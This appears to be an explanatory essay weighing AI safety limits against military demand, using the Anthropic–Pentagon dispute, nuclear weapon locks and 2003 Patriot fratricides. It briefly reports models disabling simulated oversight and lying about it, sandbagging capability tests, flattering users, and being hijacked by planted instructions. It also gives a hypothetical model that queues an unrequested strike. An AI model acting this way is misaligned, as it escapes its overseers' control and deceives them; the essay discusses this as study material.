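# Limiting AI Systems for Safety and Maximising Them for Defence: Whether the Two Goals Conflict

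## The two goals and the argument that they conflict

AI safety is the field of research and engineering that tries to keep artificial intelligence systems from causing harm through misuse or malfunction. Much of the field now works on general-purpose AI models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude. Developers train these models on very large bodies of text, and the models can then write, program, analyse documents and, given access to software tools, carry out tasks on their own. Armed forces buy the same models. The US Department of Defense (the Pentagon, also called the Department of War since September 2025) wants them for work ranging from office paperwork to planning military campaigns.

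Commentators often describe AI safety and military use of AI as opposed, because safety work limits AI systems and a military wants systems that do as much as possible. Elly Rostoum, writing for the Center for European Policy Analysis, takes roughly this view of the 2026 dispute in which Anthropic, the developer of Claude, refused to let the Pentagon use its model for mass surveillance of Americans or for lethal autonomous warfare. Rostoum describes a company that wants to limit what its technology makes possible and a government that wants to keep its options open. From the government's side, safeguards inside the model reduce scale and speed.

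### The argument step by step

The case for a conflict has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Safety work limits what AI systems can do.
2. A military gains from every ability that its systems acquire and loses from every ability that they lack.
3. Safety researchers and armed forces draw on the same general-purpose models.
4. Therefore one side's success is the other side's loss.

The conclusion depends on all three premises in their strong form. If only some safety work limits abilities, or if a military can do without some of those abilities, the two goals will conflict occasionally, which hardly anyone disputes.

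The third premise matters because if armed forces built their own models from scratch, the limits on a public chatbot would not affect them. In practice, a commercial product's limits do carry over to government use. In 2025 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the US public health agency, was using the ordinary commercial version of Claude, and the model refused some of its prompts, according to the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), a ruling in the Anthropic case.

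The Internet Governance Project, a policy research group, argues instead that the safer and more reliable an AI system becomes, the more a military will want it. In its post on the Anthropic dispute, the group cites Claude's strength in analysis and coding, and the option of running it on a customer's own servers so that classified data stays there. The post is commentary rather than measurement, and coding skill is a capability rather than a safety feature, whatever the company's reasons for developing it. The group also accepts that the Pentagon has a legitimate worry that a restriction built into the model might prevent a necessary task.

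### Capability, propensity and permission

The argument depends heavily on the meaning of "can" in the first premise. People use the word for what a system is able to do, what it is inclined to do, and what somebody may do with it.

Capability is what a system can do when someone uses it as well as possible. *Questionnaire Responses Do not Capture the Safety of AI Agents* (2026) offers a rough test: a model has a capability if it would usually succeed when it tried, unless circumstances got in the way. Propensity is what a system tends to do, including what it does unasked. The same paper illustrates the difference with a model that can talk someone through making a biological weapon but declines to. The *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026), a risk assessment of a code-writing model, makes much the same distinction between the tasks a model can complete and the behaviours it may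 show while completing them.

Permission is what a contract, rule or law allows a given user to do with a system, and it is not part of the model. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) uses the word in a related sense, for the actions that people authorise a system itself to take, such as running code or starting a financial transaction. In both senses, someone grants the permission and can withdraw it.

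A made-up example shows how the terms differ. An officer in an air force planning cell gives a model a target, the available aircraft, their fuel and the known air defences, and asks for a strike plan. If the model, with good instructions and the right map and weather tools, regularly produces plans that experienced planners would accept, it has the capability. If it cannot produce such plans, changing the contract will not make it useful for this job.

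Now suppose the officer asks only for a summary of the overnight reports on a radar site. The model writes the summary, then drafts an order for a strike on the site and puts it in the squadron's queue. Its ability is the same as before, but it now has a propensity to go beyond what it was asked to do, which few commanders would want.

Finally, suppose an analyst at a contractor has a well-behaved version of the model, under an agreement that covers logistics and excludes targeting. The model can plan the strike and would do so only if asked, but the agreement does not allow the analyst to ask. A lawyer could change the agreement in an afternoon, with no change to the model.

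The unasked strike casts doubt on both premises. Training a model not to queue its own attacks is safety work, yet the model can still plan every strike that an officer orders. The second premise is in doubt because the air force gains nothing from a system that queues its own attacks. A defender of the argument could reply that the second premise is about abilities, and that acting unasked is not an ability. That is fair, but the first premise must then be about abilities too, and the argument no longer applies to safety work that changes only a model's propensities.

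The contractor's analyst challenges the third premise, or at least the step from it to the conclusion. Two customers can use the same model on different terms, so a limit on the public need not bind an air force. But an officer who isn't permitted to use a model for a task is as hindered as one whose model can't do it. Where the limit is one of permission, the dispute is over who decides what the model may be used for.

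The remaining case is capability. If safety work actually removes the ability to plan strikes from a model that an air force depends on, the air force has lost something, and the argument that the two goals conflict is correct for that ability.

*PropensityBench* (2025), a set of tests that offers models dangerous tools and puts them under pressure to use them, found that general capability was largely decoupled from safe behaviour, and that more capable models were not inherently safer. Developers can therefore work on a model's capability or its propensities without automatically changing the other. However, *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (2026) measured four propensities, including risk aversion and the tendency to make claims beyond one's knowledge, and found that systems with similar capabilities performed differently on tasks, in predictable ways, when their propensities differed.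 Changing what a model tends to do may therefore make it more or less useful.

Testers also cannot always tell whether a model is unable to do something or unwilling to do it. Bengio and colleagues describe experiments in which models scored lower than usual on capability tests after researchers told them that high scores would bring restrictions. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) says that current tests generally cannot rule out a given harmful capability or behaviour. A military buyer needs better tests as much as a safety researcher does. The same document lists some of this assessment work as an "area of mutual interest", where even rival companies or countries may want to share what they find.

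### What safety research works on

The *International AI Safety Report* is the closest the field has to a common overview. More than 100 experts guided the 2026 edition, and over 30 countries and international organisations nominated members of its advisory panel. It covers a much wider range of work than the first premise suggests.

Some of that work removes abilities. Developers can filter dangerous material out of a model's training data, or apply "unlearning", further training that suppresses a particular kind of knowledge. Bengio and colleagues write that unlearning can make models substantially safer but also prevent some good uses of the same knowledge, and that current methods are fragile and can damage other abilities. Other work leaves the ability in place but tries to stop people from misusing it. Developers train models to refuse harmful requests, and then train them further to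 resist the tricks people use to get around refusals. They also filter the models' inputs and outputs.

The first premise is strongest here. One of the report's examples is a request to explain the key weaknesses of national biothreat response strategies. Both a defence planner and an attacker would have good reason to ask this. A model that refuses both gives the planner a false refusal, meaning that it refuses a request that is legitimate for the person making it. Bengio and colleagues list the possible trade-off between stronger safeguards and usefulness among the main challenges for policymakers.

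Work on reliability aims instead to make a system consistently do what its designers built it for. It addresses failures such as invented facts, elementary reasoning errors, breakdowns on unfamiliar inputs and mistakes in using software tools. In one medical study that the report cites, models gave potentially harmful answers to 19% of the questions. Developers respond by connecting models to databases, training them to be more factual, and piloting them in closed environments before wider release. None of these measures takes an ability away from a military user. According to the report, no combination of methods yet gives the reliability that critical domains require.

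Other work studies whether a model does what people mean. The main technique, reinforcement learning from human feedback, has people rate a model's outputs and trains the model to produce outputs they rate highly. It works, but ratings are an imperfect measure of what people want, and models trained this way sometimes flatter their users. Models can also learn the wrong lesson from good examples. In one experiment, researchers trained an AI agent to collect a coin that always lay in the same spot. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old spot, and a military system could fail in a similar way.

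This kind of work seems to serve both goals, but alignment can mean following different people's intentions. Bengio and colleagues define it as a model's propensity to use its capabilities in line with human intentions, values or norms, which may be those of developers, users, particular communities or society as a whole. A model that reliably follows its developer's intentions may therefore sometimes fail to follow a general's.

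Another problem is keeping a system within its authority. In laboratory tests, models told to reach a goal "at all costs" have switched off simulated oversight and afterwards made false statements about it. Outsiders can also turn an AI agent against its own user by planting instructions in a web page or database that the agent will read. Researchers try to contain such behaviour with monitors, "sandboxes" that restrict what an agent can touch, and humans who must approve important actions. An armed force has its own reasons to care about this, since it wants orders obeyed and boundaries kept. But a sandboxed agent cannot carry out some tasks directly, and a human approver slows down a system whose appeal may have been its speed.

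### The alignment tax

Researchers have a name for what safety training costs in performance: the alignment tax, or safety tax. *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning* (2026) defines it as a subtraction:

$$\Delta_{\text{tax}} = \Phi(\theta_{\text{pre}};\, D_{\text{eval}}) - \Phi(\theta_{\text{safe}};\, D_{\text{eval}})$$

Here $\Phi$ is a score, $D_{\text{eval}}$ is a set of general tests, $\theta_{\text{pre}}$ is the model before safety training and $\theta_{\text{safe}}$ is the model after it. If a model scored 80 before and 77 after, the tax would be 3 points. If the score went up, the tax would be negative.

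The definition concerns general utility, which is a system's performance on all the tasks that a restriction does not target. A model that refuses a question about nerve agents but does everything else as well as before therefore has no alignment tax. Yet that refusal may be the entire loss for a chemical defence unit. A low alignment tax therefore does not show how much a limit would hinder a particular military user.

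Surveys differ on whether safety training always reduces a model's general performance. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) defines the trade-off so that safety training will "inevitably" sacrifice general performance. It traces the idea to image classifiers, which lost accuracy when researchers hardened them against attack. It also cites an experiment in which Huang and colleagues trained a reasoning model on two safety datasets, and the one that gave the better safety result also caused the larger loss of general ability. Later methods have reduced the loss, but according to the survey a slight one remains. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), another survey, is more cautious because studies in this area measure different aspects of the trade-off under particular training set-ups. It treats them as a reason to measure safety and usefulness together,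 but not to assume that a loss is unavoidable.

Some of the loss of capability appears to come from how developers train models, not from safety itself. Ordinary safety fine-tuning has a model imitate, word for word, safe answers it did not write. *Reducing the Safety Tax in LLM Safety Alignment with On-Policy Self-Distillation* (2026) reports that this spreads corrections over the whole answer, including many words unrelated to safety, and so disturbs the model's general reasoning. It proposes training the model on its own answers and concentrating the changes on the few words where an answer turns safe or unsafe, which gave a better balance of safety and reasoning. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) adds synthetic text to the model's initial training data and reports only a marginal effect on general capabilities. Both results come from papers evaluating their own methods, not from independent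 tests.

*The Alignment Veto* (2025), which put cultural questions of varying sensitivity to 26 models, offers evidence on whether safety training destroys knowledge or only hides it. On the sensitive questions, safety-trained models tended to refuse more, but the answers they did give were no worse. The average accuracy score rose from about 0.48 for models without such training to about 0.66 for fully trained ones, a pattern the study describes as "gating rather than erasure". However, models can also raise their average by declining questions they would have got wrong, and findings about cultural knowledge may not apply to weapons design. If the pattern does hold in other fields, much of the knowledge a military loses through refusals is still in the model, and whoever controls the training could restore access to it.

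### The Pentagon's strategy of January 2026

Secretary Pete Hegseth set out the military demand in a memorandum dated 9 January, *Artificial Intelligence Strategy for the Department of War* (Department of War, 2026). He aims for an "AI-first" force and launches seven projects. One is to develop AI agents for everything "from campaign planning to kill chain execution" (the kill chain is the sequence from finding a target to striking it). Another would give three million civilian and military staff access to leading commercial models. He wants the newest models running within 30 days of their public release and makes this a primary criterion for buying them. A "Barrier Removal Board" that meets monthly may waive any requirement that is not in statute.

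One passage, headed "Out with Utopian Idealism, In with Hard-Nosed Realism", redefines "Responsible AI", which had been the department's label for its ethical commitments on AI. It bars the department from using models with ideological "tuning" that interferes with objectively truthful answers, and requires it to use models "free from usage policy constraints that may limit lawful military applications". A usage policy is the contractual list of uses that a developer forbids. Hegseth gives officials 90 days to set benchmarks for objectivity and 180 days, which ended on 8 July 2026, to put standard "any lawful use" language into every department contract for AI services. This clause, also known as an "all lawful uses" clause, lets the government use a model for anything the law allows, with no further limits from the vendor.

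Hegseth's reasons are mostly about speed. He argues that military AI is a race, that commercial developers set its pace, and that the United States must extend its lead over its adversaries. He concludes that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". He acknowledges both risks but doesn't estimate either. Annett and Giordano (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and a Reconfiguration of Military Power*, report another reason from Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, who says the department has historically made too little use of AI. A third reason concerns authority. According to the US District Court for the Northern District of California, Hegseth told Anthropic in February that the department's other vendors "would never hold any veto power" over it.

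Most of the memorandum supports the second premise, because Hegseth wants more ability, sooner and for more people. The "Responsible AI" passage instead deals with permission, in its objection to usage policies, and propensity, in its call for truthful answers. A safety researcher working on reliability would support that call. Even "any lawful use" accepts the law as one limit.

### Where a limit can sit

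People can place a limit on an AI system at several points between its first training and the battlefield:

- **Training data:** the developer leaves material on a dangerous subject out of what the model learns from, so that the model never acquires the ability.
- **Trained behaviour:** the developer trains the model to refuse certain requests or avoid certain actions, while the underlying knowledge may stay in place.
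- **Request filter:** a separate program, called a classifier, reads requests and answers while the model runs and can block them.
- **Access tier:** the developer offers a version or setting with fewer restrictions to vetted users only.
- **Contract:** the customer accepts the developer's usage policy, or the two sides agree on an "all lawful uses" clause instead.
- **Law:** legislatures and treaties forbid some uses whichever vendor supplies the model.
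- **Chain of command:** commanders decide which of their people may use the system, and for what.

At any of these points, the people in charge can try to impose a scoped restriction, which is a limit that applies only to particular uses, users or subjects and leaves the system useful for everything else. Limits imposed at the earlier points change the model, so they are hard for users to evade but also hard to confine to the right users. Limits imposed at the later points don't change the model and depend on people following them.

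The US District Court for the Northern District of California found that the commercial version of Claude has three layers of limits: training, safeguards that can detect and sometimes stop harmful activity as it happens, and a usage policy. In the version for national security customers, the safeguards can only record risk scores, which Anthropic cannot see. The usage policy for Pentagon work is purely contractual. Anthropic has no technical means of enforcing it and cannot directly see how the Pentagon uses the model.

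## Nuclear weapon locks: a weapon that must always work on order and never without it

The United States has decades of experience with code locks on nuclear weapons, a technical limit on a military system. People who work on these weapons call the requirement behind the locks the "always/never" rule. A weapon must always work when the president orders its use and never detonate at any other time. *Nuclear Surety*, a chapter of the Department of Defense's handbook on nuclear weapons, treats the two halves as different problems. Reliability is the probability that a weapon does what its designers intended, while safety concerns the ways it can fail.

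The two requirements can conflict. Weaver, an engineer at Sandia National Laboratories, which designs much of the safety equipment, explains in *One in a Million, Given the Accident* that any part added to prevent an unwanted detonation can also break and turn the weapon into a dud. When Sandia proposed an extra sensing switch for missile warheads in the late 1950s, the Army objected that it would hurt reliability. A Department of Defense safety manual sets the aim as "maximum safety consistent with operational requirements", which leaves open how far a safety feature may reduce reliability.

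A permissive action link is a device in or on a nuclear weapon system that prevents arming or launch until someone enters a prescribed code. It guards against unauthorised use, while other features guard against accidents. The lock restricts who can use the weapon but doesn't reduce its range or explosive power.

### Locks for the weapons in Europe

The United States introduced the locks because of nuclear weapons it had stationed with its NATO allies. Allied aircraft and missiles would carry these weapons in a war, but American custodians were supposed to hold them until then. Members of Congress's Joint Committee on Atomic Energy inspected the bases in late 1960. Representative Chet Holifield told a secret committee hearing that they had found only "a token custody" on the American side (Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, 1962). He worried about espionage, sabotage and a "Colonel's Revolt"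 in countries with unstable governments. Harold Agnew, a consultant to the committee, had suggested an electronic lock with a master control in American hands.

President Kennedy took up the idea. He and his national security adviser, McGeorge Bundy, stopped sending weapons to the allies until plans for locks were under way, according to the National Security Archive, which publishes declassified documents. In August 1961, as the Berlin crisis deepened, Kennedy asked for urgent measures to strengthen control over the weapons in NATO. The documents summarised in OpEdNews' *The U.S. Nuclear Presence* also show a fear that front-line commanders would decide on their own to fire if a larger conventional force overran them.

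Jerome Wiesner, Kennedy's science adviser, reviewed the options in May 1962. He listed four things that a lock might do, in rising order of technical difficulty:

- stop a single psychotic individual
- meet the legal and political requirements of US control
- prevent unauthorised use by American or allied forces during high tension or combat
- make a weapon useless to an organised group or foreign power that had seized it by force.

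Wiesner thought existing measures already gave some protection against a lone individual. He thought no available device could fully defeat a seizure, because that would require a weapon that destroyed itself when somebody tried to bypass the lock, but he expected the available equipment to deter unauthorised use by troops. On 6 June Kennedy chose the widest of the five programmes on offer. In National Security Action Memorandum 160, the White House's *Permissive Links for Nuclear Weapons in NATO* (1962), he ordered locks for all nuclear weapons in NATO commands, whether American or allied forces held them.

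### The services' objection and the answer to it

General Lyman Lemnitzer, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, accepted locks where foreigners might get hold of a weapon but objected to rushing them onto weapons that only Americans could reach. He told the Joint Committee in September 1962 that "we can be disarmed, in effect," by a device that kept commanders from using their weapons effectively. Communications would be fragile in a nuclear war, and if an explosion destroyed the headquarters that held the code, American units would be left with weapons that didn't work.

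Holifield agreed with much of this, although his own committee had originally pressed for locks. He had wanted them "in a discriminatory way", for weapons at risk of seizure or sabotage, and thought that putting them on American ships would cause needless delay. The argument was therefore about which weapons should have locks. Holifield also had a practical reason to take the communications problem seriously, because his committee had found that one base's link to NATO's commander in Paris ran over commercial and local telephone lines.

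Wiesner had already answered part of the objection. The device was simple, and he believed there was general agreement that it would not make the weapons inherently less reliable, though the hardware he was proposing to install in a hurry was only of development quality. He conceded that a weapon would not work if the code failed to arrive, but called this a problem of communication and management. Any level of command could hold the code. If circumstances demanded it, the code could be released to the American custodian in the field, which would restore the readiness that existed before the lock.

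The drawback of this answer is that releasing the code also restores the old level of control. Commanders would most want the code in the field during a crisis, and preventing unauthorised use in a crisis was one of Wiesner's four aims. The political scientist Vipin Narang describes such locks similarly, as controls that delay the people holding a weapon until someone removes the control and leaves the decision with them.

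The government also worked on the communications themselves, and Lemnitzer told the committee that much of a new system would be running by the end of 1962. The lock programme received the highest national priority in March 1963, but officials put off a decision on the Minuteman, a long-range missile based in the United States, until they had a feasibility report, as the Department of Defense's *Permissive Link for Minuteman* (1963) records. Today missile crews, missile submarines and strategic bombers all need a code from outside before they can use their weapons. US Strategic Command measures the communications problem as the probability that crews will receive a valid order and carry out every step needed to commit the weapon, a definition quoted in the Nautilus Institute's *Analysis of USSTRATCOM SI 526-01* (2026).

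### Weighing the two errors

Lemnitzer and Wiesner were arguing about two ways for a weapon to go wrong. It can fail when the president orders its use, or it can work when nobody with authority wants it to. A short formula puts both on one scale:

$$L = p_o \, f \, C_f + p_u \, w \, C_w$$

Here $L$ is the expected loss over some period. In the first term, $p_o$ is the chance of an order, $f$ is the rate at which the weapon fails when ordered to work, and $C_f$ is the loss from that failure. In the second term, $p_u$ is the chance of an unauthorised attempt or accident, $w$ is the rate at which the weapon works anyway, and $C_w$ is the loss if it does. A lock usually raises $f$ a little and lowers $w$ a lot. It is worth having if it lowers the second term by more than it raises the first.

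These numbers are invented. Suppose that over ten years the chance of an order to use the weapon is 1 in 100, and the chance of an unauthorised attempt or accident is 1 in 1,000. Suppose also that a weapon does 1,000 units of harm if it fails when ordered, and the same if it works without an order.

| | Fails on order | Works without authority | Loss from failing | Loss from unwanted use | Total |
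|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No lock | 5% | 50% | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| Lock, good communications | 7% | 1% | 0.70 | 0.01 | 0.71 |
| Lock, poor communications | 15% | 1% | 1.50 | 0.01 | 1.51 |

With good communications, the lock is worth having, even though it makes the weapon less ready and an order is ten times as likely as an unauthorised attempt. This holds at any failure rate below 9.9%. With poor communications, Lemnitzer is right and the lock does more harm than good. A better radio network could fix this without any change to the lock.

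Using the same numbers, suppose a crisis raises the chance of an order to 1 in 10. With good communications, keeping the lock closed now adds 2 units of loss from failures and still prevents only 0.49, so it makes sense to release the code. But if the crisis also makes an unauthorised attempt ten times as likely, the lock prevents 4.9 units of loss and should stay closed.

Nobody knows the real values, and a general and the government of a country that hosts the weapons would put very different figures on the two costs. The formula is useful mainly for helping people who disagree about a lock identify which quantity they disagree about.

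### The dispute over eight zeros

A lock only lowers the risk of unauthorised use if the people it restrains don't have the code. Bruce Blair, who according to the National Park Service served as a Minuteman launch control officer in the early 1970s, claimed that the eight-digit unlock code for his missiles was 00000000 and that every crew knew it. This code unlocked the missile for launch, whereas a permissive action link in the strict sense locks the warhead. The claim was public by June 2004, when it appeared in *Launch Codes for Dummies*, a notice on Military.com.

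The House Armed Services Committee later asked the Pentagon whether it was true. The Pentagon flatly denied that anyone had ever used a code of eight zeros to enable a Minuteman, according to Nextgov's *Pentagon Insists Nuclear Missile Launch Code Was Never '00000000'* (2014).

Blair (2015) answered with Air Force documents. A Minuteman manual in force from June 1973 gives eight zeros as the normal setting of the code switches. Its launch checklist has no step for entering a different code, and a crew member just turned a switch to "enable". The March 1978 checklist does have a step for entering a different code. Between those dates, Strategic Air Command ran a programme called Rivet Save. According to the command's official history, which Blair quotes, the command had to remove the unlock code from the launch control centre and install panels that worked only after a code arrived with the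 launch order, to prevent an unauthorised launch.

The manual supports Blair's account of how the switches were set. The evidence that they stayed at zeros during a real launch sequence is the missing checklist step and his own testimony, which he says thousands of other crew members could confirm. The Air Force's denial may depend on whether a row of zeros that nobody had to enter counts as a code. The code's location matters more than its digits, and the official history shows that until 1977 it was in the same room as the crew. Two people still had to be present, but the code itself did not prevent the crew from launching, so for them the missile belonged in the "no lock" row of the table.

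According to Blair, Strategic Air Command accepted the change to save money. It wanted fewer crews working more often, so it had to let one officer sleep on duty, which weakened the two-person rule. The command accepted the restriction of a working lock because the lock made up for the weaker rule.

### The standards of 1968

Accidents needed a different kind of limit. In the 1950s, one Pentagon study suggested that the public might accept a yearly risk of accidental explosion of 1 in 100,000 for hydrogen bombs and 1 in 125 for atomic bombs. By the late 1960s, officials were quoting probabilities without making clear whether they applied to one weapon or all of them, or to a year or a lifetime. Carl Walske, who chaired the committee that linked the military to the Atomic Energy Commission, settled the matter in a letter of 14 March 1968. Wolfgang (2012), in *The Enhanced Nuclear Detonation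 Safety Theme*, reprints his two limits on the probability of a premature nuclear detonation, which apply before a weapon receives the signal that precedes arming:

- **Normal storage and operation:** no more than 1 in 1,000,000,000 per weapon over its lifetime.
- **Accidents and other abnormal conditions:** no more than 1 in 1,000,000 per weapon for each accident or exposure.

The Department of Defense still lists these figures as design requirements for every US nuclear weapon. They cover malfunctions and accidents, but not unauthorized use by someone who has the right code.

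Wolfgang, also a Sandia engineer, calls a failure rate of 1 in a million "almost impossible to verify" because the tests would use up far more parts than the weapons programme would ever make. Engineers instead combine separate safety systems. If two systems each fail once in 1,000 cases, both will fail together once in 1,000,000, provided that no single cause can make both fail.

A 1961 accident shows why that condition matters. A bomber broke apart over Goldsboro, North Carolina, and one of its bombs came down by parachute. The bomb had four safety mechanisms, and according to Weaver the break-up and fall damaged or activated three of them. A single switch prevented detonation. After 1968, Sandia's engineers burned and broke components to see how they failed, and they redesigned weapons so that damage would leave them safe. Progress was slow, mainly because changing existing weapons was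 expensive, and in 1990 only half the stockpile had the new design.

### How far the comparison with AI goes

Nuclear weapon locks show that a limit on a military system need not weaken the military. No armed force wants its weapons to detonate in a crash or be used by a mutinous colonel, and a lock that stops the colonel still lets a commander with the code use the weapon. War on the Rocks' *When the World's at Stake* distinguishes the authority to use nuclear weapons from the physical ability to use them, which in most nuclear-armed countries lies much lower in the hierarchy. A lock narrows that gap, and an access tier for an AI model is meant to do the same.

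A nuclear lock guards one function of one device, and it checks a code regardless of why anyone wants to use the weapon. A model trained to refuse dangerous requests, by contrast, has to infer the user's purpose from the wording, which may not be enough to distinguish a defence planner from an attacker. Its false refusals therefore don't come from a broken part or a lost message, and better communications would not prevent them. Codes are also of little help for weapons that must react within seconds, such as automated air defences.

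Testing is also harder for AI, because the range of possible requests is endless. Engineers can enter wrong codes into a lock, or set fire to it, and they know what it should do each time. Even so, they had to rely on separate safety systems to reach Walske's figures. AI developers also combine safeguards, such as trained refusals and request filters. But they can't simply multiply the failure rates to get a combined rate, because a rewording that gets past one safeguard may also get past the other.

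For the Pentagon, the biggest difference between nuclear locks and limits on AI is ownership. The US government owned the weapons, ordered the locks and kept the codes, so Wiesner could promise the generals that it would release a code if it had to. When a vendor sets the limit, as in the Anthropic dispute, the government has to either ask the vendor to change the terms or find another supplier.

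## Patriot missiles in 2003 and the rules for autonomous weapons

Patriot, the US Army's air and missile defence system, cannot wait for a code as a nuclear weapon can. A ballistic missile arrives too quickly for people to carry out each step of an interception, so Patriot has a mode in which it fires unless somebody stops it. During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, Patriot batteries shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18, killing three airmen, and an American F-16 fired on a Patriot radar. The military itself imposed the limits that followed, some of them during the war.

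### How Patriot decides to fire

In *Patriot Wars*, Hawley (2017) draws on more than 35 years of work with the Patriot system as an Army engineering psychologist. He explains that Patriot fires in semi-automatic mode only after an operator authorises the engagement, while in automatic mode it fires unless an operator halts the engagement. In both modes, the operator can still abort the missile in flight.

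The automatic mode came from Safeguard, an early-1970s system for shooting down nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Patriot works lower down, where a radar track is much more likely to be ambiguous or friendly. Hawley took part in studies during Patriot's development that found its firing logic too "brittle" for use against aircraft, meaning it could not reliably handle unusual situations. When Patriot entered service in 1984, the Army's guidance to crews was not to use automatic mode.

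That changed in 1991, when crews used Patriot against Iraqi Scud missiles. According to Hawley, the Army was overconfident after that war and cut its crews' training and experience. In 1992 he wrote a paper warning about this use of automation, but the Army carried on as before.

### Three incidents in eleven days

The Tornado was returning to its base in Kuwait in the early hours of 23 March 2003. As it began its descent, a Patriot battery's software classified it as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars. The battery's crew saw the symbol for such a missile coming straight at them. They queried the aircraft's identification friend or foe (IFF) equipment, which should answer automatically with a code, and got no reply. According to the British inquiry, the Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), they had about one minute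 to decide whether to fire. They fired, but if they had waited, the system would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its flight path changed.

The inquiry lists eight contributory factors, five of them on the Patriot side. The software's criteria covered anti-radiation missiles worldwide, and the board thought they should have been much narrower, based on what Iraq was known to have. The battery's communications equipment was still in transit from the United States, so the crew reached headquarters through a neighbouring battery's radio and had a poor picture of the airspace. The crew also lacked the codes for an unencrypted IFF mode that every coalition aircraft used. The Tornado's encrypted IFF had failed, most likely because of a power fault that gave no warning in the cockpit.

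US Central Command stressed the transponder failure. *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (American Forces Press Service, 2004) reported its finding that the crew had fired in "perceived self-defense" and within the rules. The British inquiry also describes the crew as choosing to launch, whereas Hawley attributes both shootdowns to reliance on automatic mode. The mode may have made little difference here. The Army had trained these soldiers to react quickly, fire early and trust the system, so they would probably have approved the shot anyway.

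A day later, about 30 miles south of Najaf, a Patriot radar locked on to an American F-16. The pilot fired an anti-radiation missile that damaged the radar and hurt nobody, according to Central Command's account in Fox News' *F-16 Fires on Patriot Missile Battery*. This time the pilot misclassified the target. The Defense Science Board (2005), a committee that advises the Pentagon, says the battery was believed to be an enemy one.

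Allied aircrews already had reason to be nervous about Patriots. Trench Art's *In 2003, a U.S. Air Force F-16 and a U.S. Army Missile* quotes the analyst Benjamin Lambeth on crews who dropped decoys, manoeuvred hard and called controllers frantically to make a Patriot break its lock. StrategyPage's *Air Defense* (2003) claims that the battery's soldiers had taken cover from mortar fire and left the system on automatic. If so, nobody at the battery was in a position to decide anything, but the claim is uncorroborated. It is unclear how the software classified the F-16 and how long the pilot had to react.

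The third incident happened on 2 April, near Karbala, as Lieutenant Nathan White flew his F/A-18 back to his carrier. A Patriot battery mistook the aircraft for an Iraqi missile and told its command centre, which marked the track as a missile. Seconds later a second battery made the same mistake. According to the Central Command findings in the Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004), each report made the other operators more confident, and the command centre ordered the launch of two missiles.

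Hawley, who led the Army's later work on the vigilance of Patriot crews, gives a different account. After the Tornado, commanders wanted a second look before any shot, so batteries kept their launchers on standby while the software stayed in automatic mode. On 2 April, radar interference produced a false ballistic missile track. The officer in charge at the battalion ordered the batteries to bring their launchers to "ready", meaning only that they should prepare. But because the software was on automatic, the first available launcher fired. The interceptor's own seeker, which guides its final approach, found White's aircraft.

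The two accounts differ on whether the command centre meant to launch. Neither gives a decision time. An Army board later recommended a reprimand for the officer because he could have aborted the missile in flight. Hawley calls this hindsight, since the crews had done what the Army trained them to do.

### Nine missiles and 41,000 flights

Patriot performed well against its intended targets. Batteries engaged all nine Iraqi ballistic missiles that threatened the areas they were defending, and the Defense Science Board counts eight successes and one probable success. None of the missiles caused damage. The problem was the volume of coalition air traffic, about 41,000 sorties in the same 30 days.

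A simple formula shows why this matters:

$$s = \frac{eF}{H + eF}$$

Here $F$ is the number of friendly flights, $e$ is the chance that a flight ends in a mistaken engagement, $H$ is the number of enemy missiles engaged, and $s$ is the share of all engagements that hit friends. Two mistakes in 41,000 flights make $e$ only about 1 in 20,000, but with just nine enemy missiles engaged, $s$ is 2 in 11, or 18%. If Patriots had engaged 500 enemy missiles, with $F$ and $e$ unchanged, $s$ would have been 0.4%.

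In a real war of that size, other conditions would change too, and many of the 41,000 flights never came near a Patriot. Still, the calculation fits the board's findings. The board found that Patriot's largely automatic operation, with crews trained to trust the software, suited heavy missile attacks but suited this war poorly. It also blamed the weak links between air defence systems and the poor performance of the IFF system, which training exercises had already revealed.

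### What the military changed

The changes made after the shootdowns left Patriot able to find, track and hit targets, but several restricted its freedom to act. The first of these restrictions, putting the launchers on standby, failed because it added a human step without changing the automatic mode behind it, and the officer who took that step apparently did not realise what it would trigger.

After the F/A-18 was shot down, the Air Force barred the batteries from firing without specific permission for each shot, even in self-defence. Philip Coyle, a former head of weapons testing at the Pentagon, similarly argued in the Los Angeles Times' *Vaunted Patriot Missile Has a ‘Friendly Fire’ Failing* that crews need much tighter rules if they can't tell a missile from an aircraft. But ballistic missiles often arrive before crews can get permission. Hawley says the order effectively took Patriot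 out of the fight, and that by luck there were no more missiles to shoot down. General Lemnitzer had made the same objection to nuclear locks. Similar restrictions on Patriot were still in force when Hawley wrote in 2017.

The Army later added more oversight of firing decisions, which also reduces the system's freedom. Other measures reduced neither the system's ability nor its freedom. Instructors taught crews to question Patriot's classifications and added incidents like those of 2003 to the training. The British began modifying the Tornado so that every IFF failure would trigger a cockpit warning, and began introducing an IFF check with a controller after take-off. The Defense Science Board wanted safe return corridors for aircraft and better data links. Better links would make Patriot more capable and less likely to kill friendly pilots.

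Hawley doubts that the training went far enough. Courses did not get much longer, operators still routinely moved to new postings before they became experts, and similar errors still occurred in tests when events did not follow the script. Major General Michael Vane, who commanded the Army's air defence centre, described the operators' job as 23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom and one minute of panic. Hawley thinks people are very poor at watching an automated system for hours and then stepping in at the right moment.

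### Directive 3000.09

For roughly 20 years before Hawley's paper, automated air defences had operated under a requirement for "positive human control". Nobody had clearly defined it, and Hawley writes that in practice it could mean little more than having somebody at the console. The Pentagon's Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, is more detailed. The department first issued it in 2012 and rewrote it in January 2023. It sorts weapons by what they do after someone has switched them on:

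| Type of weapon | What it does once activated | Senior review |
|---|---|---|
| Semi-autonomous | Engages only the targets, or groups of targets, that an operator has selected | Not required |
| Operator-supervised autonomous | Selects and engages targets itself, while an operator can step in and stop it | Required, with exemptions for some defensive uses |
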